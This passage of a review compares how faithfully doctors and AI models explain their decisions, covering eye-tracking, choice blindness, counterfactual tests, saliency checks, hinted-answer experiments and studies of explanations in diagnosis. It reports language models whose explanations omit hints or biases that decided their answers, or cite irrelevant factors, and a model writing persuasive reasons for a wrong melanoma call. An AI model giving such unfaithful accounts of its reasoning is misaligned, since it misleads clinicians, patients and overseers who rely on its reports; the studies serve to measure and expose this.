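The low figure is less worrying because the radiologists did not search at random. If they had, about 27% of the randomly placed nodules would have fallen inside the searched region, but between 55% and 91% did, depending on the radiologist. Something at the edge of vision must have drawn their eyes towards the nodules, and a radiologist who was asked "why did you look there?" might only be able to say that it seemed worth a look. Individual radiologists still reported only between 47% and 82% of the nodules within the region they searched.

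The benefit of looking at more of an image seems to depend on the kind of image. Wu and Wolfe treat looking at less of the image as a mark of growing expertise, and compare an expert's search to looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen without checking the floor. For stacks of slices, however, the evidence suggests that looking at more helps. *Characteristics of expert search behavior* (2021) found that greater coverage strongly predicted accuracy. In *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that people missed small targets in a stack that they easily found in a single flat image. Telling them to search for longer removed 75% of those misses without adding false alarms. Twelve radiologists reading realistic artificial breast images also missed many small targets in the stacks.

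Textbooks recommend viewing an image in a fixed order to avoid leaving anything out. One version for chest X-rays starts at the windpipe, moves to the roots of the lungs, the lung linings and diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the lungs themselves, and finishes with soft tissue and bone. According to *Systematic viewing in radiology* (Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015), most radiologists, trainees and medical students say they use a fixed order, but earlier eye-tracking studies did not find one.

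Kok and colleagues measured this again with 11 students, 10 trainees and 9 radiologists. They laid a grid of 49 squares over each of five normal chest X-rays and listed the order in which each person first looked at the squares. For every pair of X-rays, they counted the fewest deletions, insertions or substitutions needed to turn one of a person's lists into the other, and divided by the length of the longer list. Scores run from 0 for identical orders to 1 for orders with nothing in common. Someone who looked at squares A, B, C, D on one X-ray and A, C, B, D on the next would score 0.5, because turning one list of four into the other takes two changes.

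The radiologists averaged 0.85 and the students 0.89, a statistically significant difference, and the paper describes the experts as more systematic. But 0.85 is close to the top of the scale, and unrelated orders will usually share a little by chance, so the radiologists were far from repeating one sequence. The measure is strict, though. A radiologist could go from windpipe to heart to bone every time and still get a high score by visiting the squares within each region in a different order. The radiologists may have been accurately describing a rough plan, or they may have been describing a rule they had learned but no longer followed.

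The textbook order may not be worth following anyway. The radiologists looked at about 50% of the squares and the students at 63%, but the radiologists did slightly better in less than half the time. In a second experiment, Kok and colleagues trained 75 medical students to view X-rays in a fixed order, to cover the whole image in any order, or to look at whatever caught their attention. The students trained to use a fixed order did no better than those who followed their attention, and those trained to cover the whole image in any order did worst.

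Radiologists resemble one another in where they look, though not in the order. *Seeing through experts' eyes*, which uses gaze recordings to train an AI model, reports that five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays divided their viewing time across the image in similar ways, spending most of it on the heart and lungs.

### Remembering where one looked

That similarity makes it harder to test whether people remember their own gaze. A radiologist who says "I looked at the heart" will nearly always be right, but so would a colleague who guessed this without seeing the film.

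In 2016 Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe tested whether people remember where they have looked or only guess. According to Wu and Wolfe's description, people viewed an everyday scene for three seconds, expecting to be asked what had changed in a second version of it. On a quarter of the trials, the researchers instead asked them to click on 12 places where they thought they had just looked. Their answers were better than random, but no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. They knew what people tend to look at, such as a mug on a desk, but had no special knowledge of where they had looked themselves.

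These people were not radiologists, and the scenes were not medical images. A follow-up, *Even if I showed you where you looked* (2017), measured how poorly people remember where they looked in crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures. It scored memory by how much circles drawn around the remembered spots overlapped with circles around the real ones. The 17 participants scored 26%, when chance would have given 21% and the best achievable score was 66%, so they covered about a ninth of the distance from guessing to perfect recall. Lighting up the place where they were looking as they searched, and dimming the rest of the picture, raised the score only to 28%.

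People do seem to remember something of where they looked. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, showed participants two patterns of eye movements and asked which was theirs. They did much worse against another person's pattern on the same picture than against random locations, but still beat chance. Recognising a pattern is easier than producing one from memory, which may explain the better result.

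Radiologists might remember more because they search images for a living, but Wu and Wolfe think they may share the problem, particularly with stacks of slices, where they would have to keep track of depth as well as position. Lago and colleagues similarly found that participants believed they had explored more of a stack than they had. This mistake matters because searchers presumably stop when they feel they have looked everywhere.

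A record of where radiologists looked can make up for some of this. Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places where their gaze had lingered but they had reported nothing, and their performance improved.

### Thinking aloud

Psychologists studying what a doctor is thinking, rather than looking at, often use a think-aloud protocol. The doctor says whatever comes to mind while working through a case, and the researchers transcribe the recording and label each remark as, for instance, an observation, a possible diagnosis or a plan. A doctor treating the woman with pneumonia might say, "Pressure's low, lactate's up, so sepsis. Has she got a bad heart? I'd like an echo before I give her much more." The transcript shows that the doctor thought of sepsis before the heart, and that worry about the heart prompted a request for a test. A rating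 of each cue's importance, given at the end of 130 cases, records neither the order of these thoughts nor the reason for the test. Speaking during the decision also gives the doctor less time to forget or tidy up their reasoning.

The method works best for reasoning that already happens in words. Kok and colleagues distinguish analytic reasoning, in which a doctor deliberately compares findings with possible diagnoses, from pattern recognition, in which a diagnosis comes to mind because the case resembles earlier ones. A doctor who recognises a pattern can report little besides the diagnosis. In the invented transcript, the two words "so sepsis" may reflect most of the doctor's expertise. Kok and colleagues add that experts' strategies become automatic with practice and that people find their own perception hard to put into words. A short transcript could therefore come from a doctor who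 thought very little or from one who recognised the problem immediately.

This weakness may explain a disagreement in the research on viewing order. Peterson, who inferred coverage from what students said, found that those who covered the whole image without following a set order diagnosed best. Kok and colleagues later measured coverage from eye movements and found no relation between coverage and accuracy. Peterson may have been measuring how thoroughly students talked about an image, which could correlate with good diagnosis for other reasons.

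Speaking can also change the decision. Radiologists make three or four eye movements a second, too many to describe aloud, so those who try have to slow down or leave most of them out. The effect depends on what clinicians are asked to say. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the psychologists who did most to establish the think-aloud method, expected that voicing thoughts as they occur would slow thinking but otherwise change it little. They distinguished this from explaining the thoughts to a listener, which requires additional thinking.

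Other evidence suggests that making doctors more deliberate can improve or worsen their performance. Kok and colleagues cite experiments in which radiologists did worse when they used a systematic checklist, apparently because it interfered with their established way of viewing images. They also cite studies in which students read heart tracings better when told to combine analytic reasoning with recognition. A doctor who has to explain every step may therefore make a different decision than they would have made in silence, even if the explanation is accurate.

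### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Researchers can rarely prove that a stated reason is false, because they do not know the true one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to solve this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

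Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of the 354 manipulated trials. Detection was no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected seconds earlier. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, so those features cannot have caused the choice. Others fitted only the original face. For example, one person holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too vague to match to either face. Raters who did not know which faces had been switched found the explanations for switched faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswitched faces.

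This result casts doubt on a listener's ability to tell true reasons from invented ones. Confidence and detail make an explanation more plausible, but here they did not indicate whether it was faithful. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, in which invention is normal and truthful reporting is what needs proof. The data do not go that far, because true and invented reasons can sound alike even if most reasons are not invented. The remark about the smile also shows that people sometimes did remember why they had chosen.

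The result does not transfer directly to medicine. Choosing the more attractive of two strangers takes seconds, has no consequences and needs no reasons beforehand. A doctor choosing between two drugs has usually learned explicit reasons to prefer one, may have written them down, and has a patient who will notice the wrong prescription. Choice blindness seems more likely when a clinical decision resembles the laboratory one, such as a quick choice between two acceptable treatments that the doctor has to defend only later, but the face experiment does not measure how often that happens.

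### What medical records add

Laboratory studies allow more control but don't involve real patients. Hospital records do, and researchers can sometimes find natural experiments in them. In a 2020 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Olenski and colleagues compared Americans hospitalized with a heart attack in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those hospitalized in the two weeks after. The two groups differ in age by a few weeks at most, so their hearts should be equally fit for surgery, but doctors were less likely to perform a coronary bypass on the patients who had just turned 80.

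The likely explanation is that "80" on a chart looks much older than "79". Few surgeons would give a birthday as a reason for withholding an operation, but the records cannot show whether they were unaware of its influence, because nobody asked them. Some may have knowingly used 80 as a rough cut-off for higher risk, and some patients or families may have felt differently about surgery at 80. The comparison shows that the birthday changed some decisions, but it does not identify which patients would have had the operation a fortnight earlier.

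In 2023, Ly and colleagues studied patients with heart failure who came to US veterans' hospitals short of breath, a symptom that either heart failure or a blood clot in the lung can cause. Before a doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit. When that note mentioned heart failure, doctors were less likely to test for a clot, and those who did test took longer to do so. Over the following month, however, clots were found about as often in these patients as in the others. This suggests that these patients were not at lower risk of a clot, and that the doctors had anchored on the note, meaning that they stuck too closely to the first explanation they met.

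Anchoring can be conscious. A doctor might readily say "triage had this down as heart failure, and it fitted", which would be a faithful explanation of a poor decision. But that doctor probably could not say whether they would have ordered the test if the nurse had written only "short of breath". Ly and colleagues could answer that question for thousands of patients taken together, but not for any one patient.

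Both studies treat the record as a reliable account of what was done, which is reasonable for operations and laboratory tests but less so for a doctor's own description of an examination. In a 2019 study, Berdahl and colleagues had observers follow trainee emergency doctors in two US hospitals, then compared the doctors' notes with what the observers had seen and recorded. The observers could confirm only about half of the body-system examinations listed in the notes, and a smaller share of the questions about symptoms.

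Observers can miss examinations, since a doctor may assess a patient's breathing or skin while talking. That is unlikely to account for half the entries, and electronic records make over-documentation easy because one click can fill in a normal result for a dozen body systems. Berdahl and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether a doctor misremembered, accepted the template's text without reading it, or knew the entry was untrue. In each case, "heart sounds normal" in the notes gives an investigator only weak evidence that anyone listened to the heart, and weaker evidence that the heart sounds influenced the decision.

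## Tests of whether AI explanations are faithful

Most tests of faithfulness involve editing the input, as the engineer did in the sepsis example, and checking whether the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, changing something it cites should change the output, and changing something it leaves out should make little difference. For instance, if a program had made the decisions that Ly and colleagues studied, anyone with access to it could delete the words "heart failure" from a triage note and run it again.

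### Changing one fact about a patient

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two descriptions of a patient differ only in age, and a language model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

A language model can give different answers and explanations for identical input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026), so a single pair of answers is not enough to test whether its explanations are faithful. Suppose a researcher asks a model about one man with chest pain 100 times, and it diagnoses heart disease 80 times. The researcher then changes one fact, asks another 100 times, and counts how often the explanations cite that fact. The results below are invented.

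| Fact changed | Diagnoses of heart disease (80 before the change) | Size of effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 62 to 42 | 30 | 50 points | 40% |
| Male to female | 55 | 25 points | 5% |
| High cholesterol to normal | 78 | 2 points | 90% |

The explanations nearly always mention cholesterol, which has no detectable effect, and hardly ever mention sex, which has a large effect. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.57. Three facts are too few for a reliable correlation, but faithful explanations would give a clearly positive one. A doctor reading any one of these explanations would see a sensible remark about cholesterol and no sign of a problem.

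Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, score faithfulness in essentially this way. A second language model identifies the facts in each question and rewrites it with one fact changed. In one demonstration, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, it still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex. On medical questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers.

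Running an AI many times removes the sample-size problem that limited the Plymouth study of GPs. With 10,000 patients instead of 130 and everything else unchanged, the standard error of a cue's weight would fall from about 0.07 to about 0.008, and a weight of 0.06 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Reruns can also show what mattered for one patient, whereas judgment analysis recovers only a doctor's general policy.

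Editing a patient's details can give misleading results. Mayne and colleagues found that one automated method produced breast cancer patients with medically inconsistent details, and a model's answer about an impossible patient may reveal little about its answers for real ones. Changing one fact at a time also misses facts that can substitute for each other. If a patient has both low blood pressure and high lactate, and either is enough for the model to recommend 300 ml/h, removing just one won't change the recommendation, even though both matter.

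In the main medical test of removing the evidence a model cites, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blacked out the quoted words one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use a clue without needing it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method gives only a lower bound on how often the models used the words they quoted.

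They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a further sign of unfaithfulness. The evidence is weak because the models had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly to begin with, and average accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

### Heat maps on X-rays

An X-ray has no list of facts to edit. A computer stores it as a grid of brightness values, which a neural network turns into a score for, say, pneumonia. The simplest saliency map shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a model that has only two inputs:

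score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here the sensitivity to the first input is w₁, and the sensitivity to the second is w₂. If w₁ is 5 and w₂ is 0.1, the map shows the first pixel as bright and the second as dark. In a real network, each pixel's sensitivity depends on millions of weights and on the rest of the image, but a computer can still calculate it.

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was not showing what the network had learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed this check. A failed map can still look coherent. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of maps that act as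 edge detectors and have nothing to do with the decision. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and heart. The same paper ran the check on its own image classifier, whose maps changed a great deal, as they should.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check is less decisive than it first appeared, because the result depends on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the correct label. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

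In 2021, Arun and colleagues applied the randomisation check and three other tests to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. All seven matched the outlines less well than a separate group of radiologists did, especially for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

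Agreement with radiologists is not the same as faithfulness. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the film, a faithful map would highlight the label and score zero against the radiologists' outlines. A map that highlighted the infected lung would score well but misrepresent how the network made its diagnosis. Low agreement can therefore mean either that the map is poor or that it accurately shows a network using the wrong part of the image.

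Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, share Rudin's objection that a highlighted area does not show how the network used it. They consider explanations of health records more useful, because a doctor knows what body mass index and glucose mean and can judge whether they make sense as reasons. But this judgment only tests whether an explanation is plausible, and the panel in the sepsis example would have passed that test.

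Explanation methods exposed a serious fault in programs that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that these networks performed very well on new images from the sources used in training but much worse on images from other hospitals. The X-rays with and without COVID-19 had mostly come from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the disease. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the films and the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right. To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative film, and the network's scores shifted accordingly, which confirmed that it was using them. A developer who had chosen the saliency method that best matched radiologists' markings might have missed the fault.

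### Giving the model a hint

Language models write their own explanations, so researchers can plant an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment that biased the questions given to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for example by reordering the answer options. The models often chose the answer that the bias favoured, and their chains of thought justified that choice without mentioning the order. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

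In the hinted-answer test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to C and look for the hint in the chain of thought:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and measuring how often a model's explanation acknowledges the hint when its answer switches to the hinted one. If 50 answers switch and 20 of the explanations acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%. The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

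In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 498 general-knowledge and science questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are approximate, because the overall rate differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 switched answers in three different ways.

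A model's acknowledgement of a hint helps a doctor only if the doctor can see it. Many models write a long chain of thought, which the user may never see, and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the chain of thought nor the visible answer did. The visible answer acknowledged it in only about a third of cases.

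In one of two studies that planted hints in medical questions, Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

A hint that states the answer outright is artificial, but hospital records also contain misleading statements. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a mistaken diagnosis that doctors copy from note to note until it reads as established history. They collected 129,405 answers by testing three models on 8,627 medical questions, each in five versions that differed by at most one sentence. In one version, the extra sentence was a fabricated clinical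 claim that supported a wrong option. In another, it asserted that the wrong option was correct. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option and, for a subset of 1,153 questions, how often its visible answer did not mention the extra sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: fabricated claim / bare assertion | Answer did not mention it: fabricated claim / bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
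| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% / 73% | 10% / 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% / 62% | 54% / 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% / 49% | 52% / 87% |

The bare assertion had more influence than the fabricated claim, and the answers mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

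The last column of the table is not comparable with Young's rates because it covers every answer, including those that rejected the extra sentence. An answer that does not mention the extra sentence can still be correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in only 2% of the answers that did not mention the fabricated claim, but in 61% of those that did not mention the bare assertion.

The chains of thought mentioned the extra sentence between 81% and 98% of the time, much more often than the answers did. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for corrupted decisions, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It caught 78% of them when it read an open model's chain of thought with guidance on what to look for, but never more than 32% when it read only the answers. Companies that sell the leading models withhold the full chain of thought, so a doctor who uses one has only the answer to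 judge by.

A hint can influence a chain of thought that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) traces such an influence by restarting a model from different points in its reasoning, which can't be done with a doctor. Linzmayer and Elhadad used this method on 40 chains of thought that had reached the wrong option without mentioning the extra sentence. They cut each one off at a series of points, added the part before the cut to the original question, without the extra sentence, and had the model finish 30 times from each point. With the fabricated claim, the wrong option typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. With the bare assertion, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through, though models may simply commit to answers late.

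Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that omits a hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because it may be incomplete without being false. This is fair when the hint is one influence among several, but less persuasive when the hint decides the answer, as it does by design in the switched cases. An auditor could not learn why the answer changed from an explanation that omitted the hint.

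Mayne and colleagues object that these tests work only while models are easy to fool, so they will stop producing useful results as models improve. That has already happened with the order of options. Afolabi and colleagues tried to bias their three models by always putting the right answer second in the examples, with almost no effect. Hints still work, however, as GPT-5.4's 49% shows.

### Predicting the next answer

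Mayne and colleagues propose a test that does not rely on tricks. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will conclude about a similar patient. They showed a second model one patient, the first model's answer and a new patient who differed in at most two features. The second model predicted the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

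gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in the predicting models' accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or recurring breast cancer, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, beyond general medical reasoning. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction.

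*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, where the models' ordinary explanations did not help anyone predict their behaviour. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The two results are compatible, since a short list of patient features leaves much less to explain than an open-ended request. In clinical use, the favourable result applies best to risk predictions from a fixed set of measurements, while asking about a strange answer for a complicated patient would be closer to the unfavourable one.

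### Doctors and models on comparable tests

Like judgment analysis, these tests assume that an accurate account of one's reasons should predict how one's decisions change with the facts. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to running judgment analysis on a language model. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had a random set of weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, but the models saw only example choices, not the weights. The researchers then used regression to infer the weights from the models' new choices, as Evans and colleagues did for GPs, and separately asked the models to report them.

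The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Accuracy also improved for choices that the first round of training had not covered. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

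These figures are not directly comparable with the GPs' average of 0.66 to 0.69. The GPs weighed 13 cues in a medical decision, and Harries calculated a correlation for each doctor separately, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 weights from 100 kinds of everyday choice. A GP could also score reasonably well by describing accepted medical practice, as Harries suspected some did. The models could not score well by describing typical preferences, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Their lower score may therefore be better evidence of self-knowledge, although the training that taught them the preferences might also have taught them to report those preferences.

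A simpler measure is whether a model correctly names the attribute that mattered most in its decision. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) inferred that attribute from models' choices on topics that included drugs, and the models named the same attribute 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties between attributes.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) explains that a poor match can result from inconsistent judgments, or from differences between the researcher's cues and the ones the judge has in mind, as well as from poor self-knowledge. Inconsistency probably accounts for more of the mismatch in doctors than in models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put each of 50 ethical dilemmas to 12 models ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82%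 of the dilemmas. People are usually much less consistent when they judge the same case twice.

Chandak and colleagues also gave the same dilemmas to 25 physicians, and used one method to infer how much weight both physicians and models gave to patients' autonomy, benefit, avoidance of harm and fairness. Most models fell within the physicians' range. Because these weights were inferred from choices, the comparison shows whether models and doctors have similar priorities but not whether either can describe them.

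In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) instead compared physician trainees' stated reasons with GPT-4o's. They gave 36 trainees and the model identical instructions to label each sentence of a case as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the trainees' 47.7% of the time. As with the radiologists' outlines, agreement does not establish faithfulness, because both sets of labels could be wrong about what had produced the answers.

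Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the choice blindness experiment on people and models, using a non-medical task. Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written texts and then explained their choice, but sometimes the text they had rejected was swapped in for the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. When Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the other text, nine almost always objected. But the models still had their earlier answer and reasoning in the conversation, whereas the people had to rely on memory. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, the share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

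A direct comparison would give GPs and models the same patients, ask both to rate the importance of each cue, and infer the weights each actually used from their decisions. The models would also have to be limited to 130 patients. With thousands, their inferred weights would contain much less random error than the doctors', so their stated weights would appear to match better even if they were no more accurate.

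## Experiments on how explanations change diagnostic accuracy

Doctors can make better decisions with an unfaithful explanation, or ignore a faithful one. To measure how explanations affect accuracy, researchers give clinicians cases with a known diagnosis, vary what the software shows them, and count the correct diagnoses. This is simpler than scoring sepsis doses, which needed a panel of experts to rate every option.

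### What an experiment has to compare

An experiment on how explanations change diagnostic accuracy needs three groups of clinicians. One works without AI, one sees the AI's answer, and one sees the answer with an explanation. If researchers compare only the first and third groups, they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. They also need to include cases that the AI gets wrong and score them separately.

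| What the doctors see | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Average if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Answer alone | 85% | 35% | 75% |
| Answer with explanation A | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Answer with explanation B | 90% | 45% | 81% |

Explanation A makes doctors follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, while explanation B helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both would appear to work if we looked only at average accuracy, but A makes doctors less accurate when the AI is wrong and the patient depends on them to catch the mistake.

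Measuring overreliance also requires a group without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Hard cases mislead both doctors and software, so the best estimate of overreliance is the difference of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

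### Wrong advice with no explanation

Radiologists can readily follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They told the radiologists that the suggestions came from an AI system, but they had chosen the categories themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), inexperienced radiologists picked the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

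These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the gain from right ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have scored alone. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60%, for instance, the right suggestions raised its score by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed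 only 30 readings per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Experience may protect less against an AI that fails to mark something. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these cases.

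### Heat maps that gave away the fault

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-rays. Each participant judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with an AI prediction, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

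Most of the results come from *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news release from the University of Michigan, the researchers' own institution. The figure for the biased model with heat maps comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

| What the clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of about 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
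| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The bias was clearly visible in the heat maps. The researchers had trained one model to recognise patients aged 80 or over and presented its output as a likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density reflects age, and largely left out the lungs. Clinicians who understood this would have disregarded the prediction, and if all of them had done so, accuracy would have returned to about 73%. But showing the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven percentage points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

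Faithfulness was therefore not enough. Jabbour says that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates, and a coloured patch on a collarbone does not make clear that the model is guessing the patient's age. But the heat maps did not increase overreliance, since accuracy was slightly higher with them in both comparisons. The comparison differs somewhat from the ideal design because the standard model was sometimes wrong.

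### Skin photographs and a second model's reasons

Primary care physicians seemed to do best with no explanation in an experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, the title given in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

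In one experiment, 153 physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin disease and gave up to three diagnoses per photograph. An AI model that was right about 79% of the time provided a prediction and its confidence. Some physicians saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing only the prediction and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 points when physicians also saw the written explanation.

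The 8.1-point difference is weak evidence against written explanations because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The 95% confidence interval ran from 21 points in favour of the plain prediction to 4 points in favour of the written explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports without this qualification that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. It is safer to conclude only that the written explanations showed no sign of improving accuracy.

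One neural network made the prediction, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons supporting it, even when it was wrong. These reasons could not show a physician why the first model had made a mistake. In one example shown to lay participants, GPT-4V described an unusual but harmless mole as though it met the criteria for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer.

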